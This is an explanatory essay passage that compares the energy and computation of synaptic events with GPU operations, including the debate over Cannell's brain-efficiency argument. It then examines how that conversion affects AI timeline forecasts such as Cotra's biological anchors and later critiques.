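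Landauer's limit is too loose to show much about what a single synaptic event is worth. If a brain runs on 20 watts and has 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, each event has enough energy for about seven million bit erasures at the limit. An event could therefore be equivalent to one logic gate operation or to thousands of multiplications.

### What a synaptic event costs

Nobody has metered individual synaptic events throughout a human brain, so the published costs come from dividing up larger totals. Sandberg describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assumed 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second and 10¹⁵ synapses:

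- Spikes: 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts
- Synaptic transmission: 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁴ joules = 10 watts

The second line gives 10 femtojoules per synaptic event (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Counting molecules gives the same result, since transmission at a synapse uses about 100,000 ATP molecules at 10⁻¹⁹ joules each. Dividing all the energy the brain uses among its synaptic events gives 20 femtojoules per event. The figures in *More than MACs*, including an assumed rate of 0.7 spikes a second, give 29 femtojoules with 10¹⁵ synapses and 290 with 10¹⁴. So 10 to 30 femtojoules is a fair estimate only if the count of 10¹⁵ synapses is right.

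The comparison also depends on which energy is counted. Sandberg reports Peter Lennie's estimate that 38% of the brain's energy goes to maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their support cells, 13% to spikes, and only about 1% to releasing and recycling transmitter and moving calcium. The brain's full 20 watts is the best figure to compare with a chip's power use, because the H100's 700 watts also covers everything the chip does.

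For the H100, the cost is

700 watts ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP

This is 0.7 picojoules, or 700 femtojoules. If a synaptic event costs 20 femtojoules, the comparison comes out as follows.

| One synaptic event does the work of | Energy the H100 uses for that work | More efficient machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 FLOPs | 70,000 femtojoules | Brain, by 3,500 times |
| One multiply-accumulate | 1,400 femtojoules | Brain, by 70 times |
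| One FLOP | 700 femtojoules | Brain, by 35 times |
| A hundredth of a FLOP | 7 femtojoules | Chip, by about 3 times |
| One transistor switching, if 1% switch per tick | 0.5 femtojoules | Chip, by about 40 times |

The fourth row could be right. If the brain uses a hundred noisy synaptic events to convey what a program could represent with one number, each event is worth about a hundredth of an operation. With 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 10¹⁵, every row would shift tenfold in the chip's favour. The energy measurements are the same in each row, so we can't use them to determine which row is right.

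As Sandberg says, starting from an assumed number of operations "will give you any answer you want". For example, the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, nearly as much power as all of humanity uses, while a brain needs 10 watts. He inferred that efficiency would have to double 40 times, which would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that, at 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for computers of the time, Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most published estimates. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a single H100 can do it with 700 watts, about 14 billion times less power than Krauss's figure. Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 36,000 of that difference, and the assumption of fewer operations accounts for the other factor of 400,000.

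Sandberg's own calculations show that the brain's apparent efficiency depends on what counts as useful computation. He first compares the energy limit with the computation needed to emulate ion channels in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, 1.2 million FLOP/s for each synapse, and finds synapses "fairly computationally efficient". With the corrected Landauer figure, a synapse's share of the brain's energy would be enough for only about seven bit erasures per FLOP, which makes the brain look nearly perfect. He then measures the rate at which a network loses information about its past state. In one simple model, this is about one bit per neuron per spike, or 10¹¹ bits a second for a brain, and erasing that many would take less than a billionth of a watt. The brain's 20 watts is more than ten billion times that limit, so by this measure it looks extremely wasteful.

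If we hold the conversion fixed, energy use can at least show how chips have changed. In 1998, Sarpeshkar compared the brain with a microprocessor that did about 6 million operations per joule, and estimated that the brain was at least ten million times more energy-efficient. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, roughly 230,000 times as many as that microprocessor. That would reduce the brain's advantage to about 44 times, although his figure for the older chip came from a real task and the H100's is a maximum.

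### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell has made the most ambitious attempt to get from energy to the value of a synapse. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long essay on the online forum LessWrong, he argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for a computer of its size. If he is right, most of the energy that goes into a synaptic event does necessary work, and engineers have little room to build something more efficient. The argument goes:

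1. In each event, a synapse does what AI hardware does with a weight. It reads the stored value, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and updates it so that the network learns.
2. The multiplication has to be about as precise as 8-bit arithmetic, at least in the more precise synapses. AI systems seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and measurements of synapses suggest around 5.
3. A synapse multiplies in analogue form, by letting through a certain number of charge carriers, such as ions. That number fluctuates at random, and each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many carriers. Eight bits takes 4⁸, or about 65,000, and Cannell uses a figure of about 100,000.
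4. Each carrier needs about 0.1 electronvolts to stand out from the noise of heat. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.) A multiplication therefore costs 1 to 1.6 femtojoules.
5. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second, that adds up to somewhere between 0.1 watts and a little over 1. Sending signals along the brain's wiring needs up to about 1 watt more.
6. The brain uses about 10 watts, by his figure, so it can't be far above the minimum.

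Cannell adds that about 100,000 ions actually cross the receiving neuron's membrane in a typical transmission, and takes this as support. That is enough ions for 8-bit precision, but it doesn't show that the synapse achieves that precision or that the brain would work any worse without it.

### A prize for checking it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel admired the essay but said he couldn't judge whether it was correct, so in 2023 he announced *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Cannell supported the idea and offered to match the money. The post drew more than a hundred comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel judged them as a layman, by whether they made new and substantial technical arguments. Four people won $150 each: Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil, and two contributors who use the names DaemonicSigil and spxtr. Gietelink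 Oldenziel said the debate had left him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position, and that the physical model behind it was probably invalid. His doubts are some evidence against Cannell, but the contest didn't settle who was right.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil mainly objects that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers and erase only the 16 bits it started with, at about 0.02 electronvolts each, or 0.32 electronvolts in total. Cannell's carriers need about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy that represents a bit whenever they erase it, and conceded that he should always say so.

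Much of that gap depends on how exotic a machine we allow. The best conventional multiplier in the analysis Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits, which would take about 9.5 electronvolts at Landauer's minimum. If the multiplier has 3,000 transistors, as Sarpeshkar estimated, and each needs about 1 electronvolt to switch reliably, as Cannell believes, the total is 3,000 electronvolts, only half the energy of the analogue version. So Cannell's figure is reasonable for 8-bit multiplication with familiar parts, but it is an engineering estimate, not a law of thermodynamics.

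His estimate for wiring faces stronger objections. Cannell says that moving a bit one millimetre along a wire takes about 100 femtojoules, or 10 with a low voltage and complex error correction. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* checked this against 10-gigabit Ethernet, which sends data through 100 metres of copper cable and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. If the cable carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction, it uses 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than the supposed minimum. One of spxtr's winning comments likewise described a coaxial cable that would use less energy than this bound allows. These cables show that the bound isn't a general law, but they are much thicker than axons, so they don't prove that a brain's wiring could use less energy.

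Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the brain's energy use about a million times above the thermodynamic limit. In the prize thread, he based his objection on the number of particles involved. By his figures, a spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and sends thousands of ions through a membrane, and the cells then have to pump them all back. Each step wastes energy, and he couldn't see how a process with so much apparent redundancy could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell answered that it would be very wasteful if the synapse computed only a one-bit AND, but that storing a weight, multiplying by it and learning require about that many particles.

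Both of them are right given what they assume about the synapse's job. The rule in Cannell's third step shows how much depends on it:

| Useful precision of one event | Carriers needed | Minimum energy | How far 20 femtojoules is above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 1 femtojoule | 19 times |
| 4.7 bits | about 680 | 0.01 femtojoules | about 1,800 times |
| 1 bit | 4 | 0.00006 femtojoules | about 300,000 times |

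The answer therefore depends on whether a synaptic event does a multiplication of about 8-bit quality, and whether the brain needs it to. Other evidence makes this doubtful. Even the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found describe a synapse's size, and a single spike through one release site conveys at most one bit. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but replies that the precise ones dominate the average because they need so much more energy. This would answer the objection if a fair share of events had 8-bit precision, but he assumes that they do without showing it.

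Several commenters similarly complained that Cannell had assumed how much work a synapse does. One said he had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. Another parodied his question as "how much brain do you need to simulate one brain". Cannell denied relying on emulation, which seems fair because his 100,000 carriers come from a rule about noise. He also said that how well the brain uses its synaptic operations is a separate question about software. People rate a GPU by its maximum FLOP/s even when a badly written program wastes most of them, and he thinks we can rate a brain the same way.

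A commenter on the award announcement explained why the two ratings differ. A chip that can do a million FLOP/s can take any million pairs of numbers and return their correct sums or products one second later. A brain with 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second can't be used this way, because you can't choose the numbers or reassign a synapse in the visual cortex to do accounting. Nobody can rearrange neurons into any circuit they like, as engineers can with logic gates.

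Cannell called this nonsense, because brains constantly grow, shrink and rewire synapses while a chip's transistors stay where they are. This rewiring does make the brain very adaptable, but it happens slowly, through the brain's own learning, whereas a program can give a chip's multipliers a completely different job in the next microsecond. The objection shows that a total of synaptic events doesn't measure performance the way FLOP/s does, so the energy per event doesn't give the energy per unit of performance. It doesn't show that synaptic events are worth little.

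### Communication and computation

So far, the energy attributed to a synaptic event has included a share of everything the brain does. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert tried to separate the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to send signals. They estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. They counted spikes and transmitter release as communication, and counted the way a neuron combines its inputs and reaches its threshold as computation.

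This result is unrelated to the factor of 35 between the brain and the H100 in the earlier table, and the similar numbers are a coincidence. If we compare only the computing share of the brain's energy with a FLOP, a synaptic event takes about 36 times less energy, and the brain's advantage grows by the same factor. But for a fair comparison, we would then have to leave out the energy a chip uses to move data, which also accounts for most of its energy use when it runs a neural network.

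Communication is also hard to separate from computation. A synapse sends a signal and weights it in the same event, so the transmitter that Levy and Calvert count as communication also does part of what a multiplier does on a chip. Counting it as computation would give a smaller ratio of communication to computation energy for the same neurons. Still, if sending signals takes so much more energy than combining them, the brain's energy use mostly reflects how many signals it sends and how far, and is a poor guide to how complicated a calculation each signal sets off.

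### How far chips have closed the gap

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compares energy use in two ways. The first is energy per word, which avoids converting synapses into a machine equivalent. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. He took public measurements of 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips, counted two tokens (the pieces of text that such models process) per word, and found that the models used less energy per word than the brain. The comparison assumes that a word from a model is worth as much as a word from a person. It also includes the energy the brain uses for seeing, hearing and running the body during speech, which he defends by arguing that a brain can't switch these off.

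For his other comparison, Olin-Ammentorp treats a synaptic event as one operation and estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators he surveyed fall below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or pass it. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits, so it is close to the brain's lower figure but less than a tenth of the upper one. If past trends continue, he expects a digital multiplication to use no more energy than a synaptic event within about a decade.

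Those chip figures leave out the energy needed to bring the weights to the arithmetic circuits. In the prize thread, Cannell estimated that a GPU needs at least 10 picojoules to fetch one 8-bit weight from its memory chips, about 14 times what the H100 uses for a FLOP. Fetching 10¹⁴ weights a second would therefore take at least a kilowatt. The brain avoids this energy use by keeping each weight at its synapse.

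AI companies reduce the cost by handling many requests at once, which is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E = m + k ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the cost of loading the weights, and m is the extra cost of each request. For example, if loading the weights took 100 joules and each request added 1, a single request would cost 101 joules, but a batch of 100 would cost 2 joules each. Larger batches also make each user wait longer.

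For a network as large as a brain, batching greatly reduces the energy used per copy. The 1,250 H100s needed to hold 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would draw up to 875 kilowatts, as much as about 44,000 brains. If they ran one copy of the network at one event per synapse per second, they would use up to 9 nanojoules per synaptic event, hundreds of thousands of times the brain's 20 femtojoules. Cannell calculates that about 1,000 GPUs could instead run 1,000 copies of one shared network for about a megawatt, or a kilowatt per copy, about 100 times the power he assumes for a brain.

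## How much does the answer move AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually that of people. Forecasters have used brain FLOP/s estimates for this in two ways. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when people could afford a computer as powerful as a brain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how large an AI model would have to be, and then how much computation it would take to train it. Changing the number of FLOPs assigned to each synaptic event moves the date in both methods, but it moves Cotra's further.

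### Dating the hardware

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's switching operations, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations a second. The computers he worked with did about a million. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new one-chip computers. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1978, still gives ten years.

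In the 1980s Moravec switched to his retina method. Scaling up by the number of neurons, he estimated 10¹³ operations a second for the brain and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, which raised the figure to 10¹⁴. The best supercomputers of 1998 had only a few per cent of that, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. But the date hardly moved, and he now expected a $1,000 computer to be fast enough by about 2030. New data had shown that the price of computing was falling faster than he had thought, which more than made up for the tenfold increase. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives a slightly earlier date, with the hardware available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

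Kurzweil had estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet in 2001 he gave a date of 2023, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of AI forecasts on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Kurzweil expected the price of computing to fall even faster than Moravec did.

These were quite good forecasts of hardware. One H100 performs ten times as many operations a second as Moravec's estimate for the brain, and 20 of them match Kurzweil's, although an H100 costs far more than $1,000. Moravec expected intelligence to come later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected computers with 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after people could buy them cheaply.

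A computer that can run a brain-sized model is not much use until someone has trained the model, which takes far more computation than running it. Alexander says that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would take tens to hundreds of years on the kind of computer that can run it. Moravec and Kurzweil left training out of their hardware dates, while Cotra centred her forecast on it.

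### From synapses to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Her main method goes like this:

1. Take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the central estimate for the brain, using Carlsmith's work.
2. Assume that AI designs are less efficient than the brain and need ten times as much computation. This gives 10¹⁶ FLOPs per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For a language model, that is about three or four words.
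3. Divide by about 30 to get the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.
4. Estimate how many examples a model with that many parameters needs to learn from.
5. Multiply the number of examples by the length of each one, and by the computation the model does per subjective second.

As a formula,

training FLOPs = F × H × K × Pᵅ

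where F is the FLOPs per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of examples. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A slot machine gives its answer in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years to find out whether it was a good idea.

In one of her worked examples, Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8. With those values and a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives

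10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOPs

She used wide probability distributions rather than single values. Her own median for horizons around this length is 3 × 10³⁴, roughly a hundred billion times what GPT-3 took (about 10²³).

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considers values from one second to 32 years. Much of what people do might need only a short horizon. For example, a model that answers customer service calls can mostly learn from how it handles each sentence. But she thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution gave people this ability by selecting among animals that lived for months or years, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

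Synapses also affect the forecast after its first step, though less obviously. To get from F to P, Cotra assumes that a model would use each parameter 0.1 to 10 times a second, partly because a synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. She also considers how fast people talk and react.

The tenfold adjustment in the second step relies partly on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. The artificial versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. He included a comparison of the brain with NVIDIA's V100 chip in FLOPs per watt, for which he had to assume how many FLOPs a brain performs. The adjustment therefore depends partly on the estimate it is supposed to adjust.

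Cotra also considered three estimates of the training computation that don't scale up today's neural networks. The lifetime anchor takes the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs, and multiplies it by about 1,000 because AI learns less efficiently than children. She then raised the median tenfold, since companies would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. She treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, that performs 10,000 FLOP/s. One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so that is roughly one FLOP per synapse per second.

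All six anchors therefore depend on what a synaptic event is worth, but to different degrees.

| Anchor | Median training FLOPs | If each synaptic event were worth ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 10 times as much |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | About 60 times as much |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10 times as much |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | About 60 times as much |
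| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | About 60 times as much |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10 times as much |

The last column applies the formula above and ignores Cotra's adjustment for amounts that companies had already tried. She gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65% and the other three 25%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOPs would have cost $300 quadrillion, far more money than there is in the world. But Cotra expected three trends to make such a training run affordable, according to a 2022 summary of her method by the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training runs would grow quickly until 2025 and then double every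 two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

### How far an error moves the date

Forecasters combine these trends into "effective compute", the computation a developer can afford multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose it grows by a factor of g each year. If a forecaster's brain estimate is wrong by a factor of e, and the computation required rises in proportion to it, then the date is wrong by

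log e ÷ log g years

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Alexander published in February 2026, gives two values for g. Cotra's assumptions amount to growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's more recent figures give 10.7-fold. For a 100-fold error, the formula gives

2 ÷ 0.556 = 3.6 years at 3.6-fold growth

2 ÷ 1.029 = 1.9 years at 10.7-fold growth

A 100-fold error is the distance from the middle of Carlsmith's range to either end. Counting a synaptic event as a FLOP rather than as a transistor switching makes about a 100,000-fold difference on an H100, if every transistor switches at every clock tick. That difference moves the date by 9 years at the slower growth rate and 4.9 years at the faster one. Because computation grows exponentially, a large disagreement over how many FLOPs to assign to a synapse makes a much smaller difference to the date.

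The shift is larger if bigger models need more training data. In Cotra's formula, a brain estimate that is ten times higher means the model needs ten times as much computation to run and has ten times as many parameters. Because it has more parameters, it needs about six times (10^0.8) as many training examples, so the training computation rises about 63-fold. Cotra rounds this up to about two orders of magnitude in training computation for each order of magnitude in model size.

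| Error in the brain estimate | Fixed amount of data, 3.6-fold growth | Fixed amount of data, 10.7-fold growth | Data grows with the model, 3.6-fold growth | Data grows with the model, 10.7-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 1.0 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold | 3.6 years | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 100,000-fold | 9.0 years | 4.9 years | 16.2 years | 8.7 years |

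These figures assume constant growth, which can't last. Once spending reached Cotra's limit, it could grow only as fast as the economy, which she put at 3% a year. Cheaper computation and better algorithms would each add about 30% a year. Effective compute would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, and a 100-fold error would move the date by eight years even with a fixed amount of data. So the brain estimate matters most to people who expect AI to arrive after the rapid growth in spending has ended.

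Horizon length is also more uncertain than the brain estimate. Cotra's range of horizon lengths covers nine orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four. The weights and growth rates depend on judgement too. In 2022, Alexander changed several of these inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet, for example by giving more weight to the lifetime anchor and cutting the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065 with the value of a synapse unchanged.

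### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, published in December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even if Cotra had the right number for the brain, we couldn't use it to predict when AGI will arrive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything a person can.)

His main example, which Alexander quotes at length, is energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOPs seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AGI computes.

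Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra had misunderstood how algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the best AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with many layers, and no plausible amount of computation would have made up for that. He expected AGI to come from methods nobody had thought of yet or, if some researchers already knew the methods, to come much sooner than Cotra predicted.

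The track record seemed to support Yudkowsky. By his account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Computers reached the projected speed in 2008, but the AI didn't arrive. (Moravec's own history gives 2020 or 2030 for the same estimate, but that is for a $10,000 computer, and a supercomputer would get there much earlier.) Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. The law is only approximate, since Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were both 22 years away, but it raises the suspicion that forecasters adjust their assumptions until they get a date that feels reasonable.

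Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if power use were related to AI progress as computation is. AI systems have improved fairly steadily as developers used more computation. They also began to do well at vision and speech, abilities that evolution presumably refined over a long time, when their computation was within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Nothing similar is true of power use, excluding the power that computers waste. This answers the analogy well and supports computation in general as a measure of progress, but it doesn't show that AI becomes as capable as people when its computation reaches the brain's.

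Other defenders argued that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they have enough computation to use them. In Christiano's example, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware offered well over 1,000 times as much computation as the winner used. That suggests hardware mattered more, but he pointed out that the answer changes for reaching the 2015 standard, which the old programs could hardly do on any hardware.

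If researchers do find good algorithms that quickly, a brain estimate can serve as an upper limit on the computation they need. They should be able to match the brain once computers have as much computation as it does, and sooner if the brain's methods are inefficient. Karnofsky used the forecast in a similar way on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought that AI models would probably reach the size of the human brain within about a decade, and that this century would probably bring enough computation for even some of the most demanding anchors. Those claims hold even if the brain estimate is far off, because they are limits rather than predictions of a particular year.

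Yudkowsky's objection works against anyone who treats the brain estimate as the amount of computation that AGI will require. It has less force against Carlsmith's claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, given the right software. But predicting when AGI will arrive also requires an assumption about how long it will take to find that software, and studying synapses doesn't help much with that.

### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

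By 2026, a median of 2052 looked much too late to most people who follow the subject. Alexander describes current views as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who think today's methods will fail altogether. He mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 3 times.

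| | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in computation per year | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | About 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth in effective compute per year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first figure for Cotra is 3.6 divided by 1.3. (3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two totals. Much of the rest comes from companies training for longer, which Cotra ignored.

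Cotra based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a transformative model would be harder than progress on a simple test. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on hard tasks, because researchers have already made most of the easy gains on simple ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the forecast.

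We can roughly check how much the growth rate matters. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043, 23 years after 2020. At 3.6-fold a year, 23 years of growth comes to about 13 orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold a year, the same growth takes a little over 12 years and ends in 2032. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model in 2025, he got 2030. Moving the date from 2043 to 2032 without changing the growth rate would mean cutting the computation required about a million-fold.

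Alexander thinks the anchors themselves did little harm to the forecast. The highest and lowest largely cancel out, and the forecast hardly changes if you keep only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He thinks Cotra built a good model but used one bad number in it.

A critic of Alexander's post replied that the method itself had failed. Multiplying rough guesses can work when each guess is close. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of about five. But if nobody has a sound way to estimate one of the factors, getting the others right doesn't help, and neither does averaging several unsound estimates. Worms account for almost all of the computation in Cotra's calculation for evolution, and the critic thought this showed that the anchors were no longer connected to how people became intelligent.

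The critic and Alexander also disagree about whether the new methods Yudkowsky had in mind have arrived. Since 2024, AI systems have improved partly by doing more computation before they answer (test-time compute). The critic counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it improves AI without a larger training run. Alexander thinks it is too small a change to count as a new paradigm or to explain much of an error of many orders of magnitude.

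Alexander's correction explains why the forecast was late, but he could choose which number to correct after seeing what had happened. A model with this many uncertain numbers can produce 2030 in several ways. The correction therefore supports the biological anchors less than it supports the idea that computation drives progress.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Most of the comparisons behind Cotra's efficiency adjustment, such as the one between dialysis machines and kidneys, have nothing to do with AI algorithms, so they would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet at 3-fold a year, 20 years of progress would make algorithms more than three billion times as efficient. That rate applies to training and the adjustment applies to running a model, so the two aren't directly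 comparable, but an adjustment for the state of AI in 2020 should depend on how advanced AI was that year.

Schneider-Joseph quotes the adjustment as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, but Cotra uses only one when calculating model size. If training data grows with the model, the difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude moves the date by 4.9 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and by 2.6 years at 10.7-fold. That is nearly as much as a 100-fold error in the value of a synapse would move it.

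### Did events test the synapse conversion?

The answer hardly moves AI timelines. Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because effective compute grew faster than she expected, which would have happened however much computation a synaptic event represents. AGI had also not arrived when Alexander wrote, so nobody could compare the computation it took with the amount she predicted.

A correct forecast of when AI arrives wouldn't show that either the brain estimate or the horizon length was right, because errors in the two can cancel. In Cotra's formula, cutting the brain estimate 100-fold reduces the training computation about 4,000-fold, and lengthening the horizon from 8 seconds to nine hours raises it by about the same factor. A forecaster who made both changes would predict the same date as before.

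Extreme conversions are easier to test. If a synaptic event were equivalent to one transistor switching, a brain would perform the equivalent of about 7 billion FLOP/s. By Cotra's method, a transformative model would then need about two billion parameters. With a horizon of half a minute, training it would take about 10²³ FLOPs, as much as GPT-3 took. GPT-3 has more than 40 times as many parameters, but in 2020 Cotra judged it much less useful than a person for almost any job that involves language. So either the conversion is far too low, or a transformative model needs a much longer horizon or a much larger allowance for inefficient design. This is some evidence against equating synaptic events with transistor switchings, but it isn't enough to distinguish between one FLOP per event and 100.

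### What forecasters use in 2026

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes updated forecasts based on measurements of AI systems instead of brains. It tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and how much money AI companies earn.

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, which is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length for training. In February 2026, Alexander described AI as progressing through tasks that take people hours and nearing those that take a full day. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months.

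A forecast from these numbers needs no conversion between synapses and transistor operations. Going from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of about 170 takes 4.4 doublings. That would take about a year and a half if the time horizon doubles every four months, or about two and a half years if it doubles every seven. The forecast is uncertain for other reasons, such as whether the doubling will continue and whether test tasks resemble real work. Alexander warns that a few weeks of real work may correspond to a quite different length on METR's scale.

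Measures of coding speed and revenue help with that because they come from AI in use. But a programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily finish projects twice as fast, and a company's revenue depends on its prices and competitors as well as on what its AI can do.

Some of Cotra's framework survives in this work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has praised her model, but he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much computation AGI would take. Forecasters still track computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending, none of which requires them to estimate how much computation a synapse performs.

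Brain estimates are still a useful rough check on whether hardware is holding AI back. Large AI companies have many times the 1,250 H100s that could store a weight for every synapse, and those chips could do more arithmetic than even the top of Carlsmith's range requires. If that range is right, the date that Moravec and Kurzweil were trying to predict has already passed for those companies.
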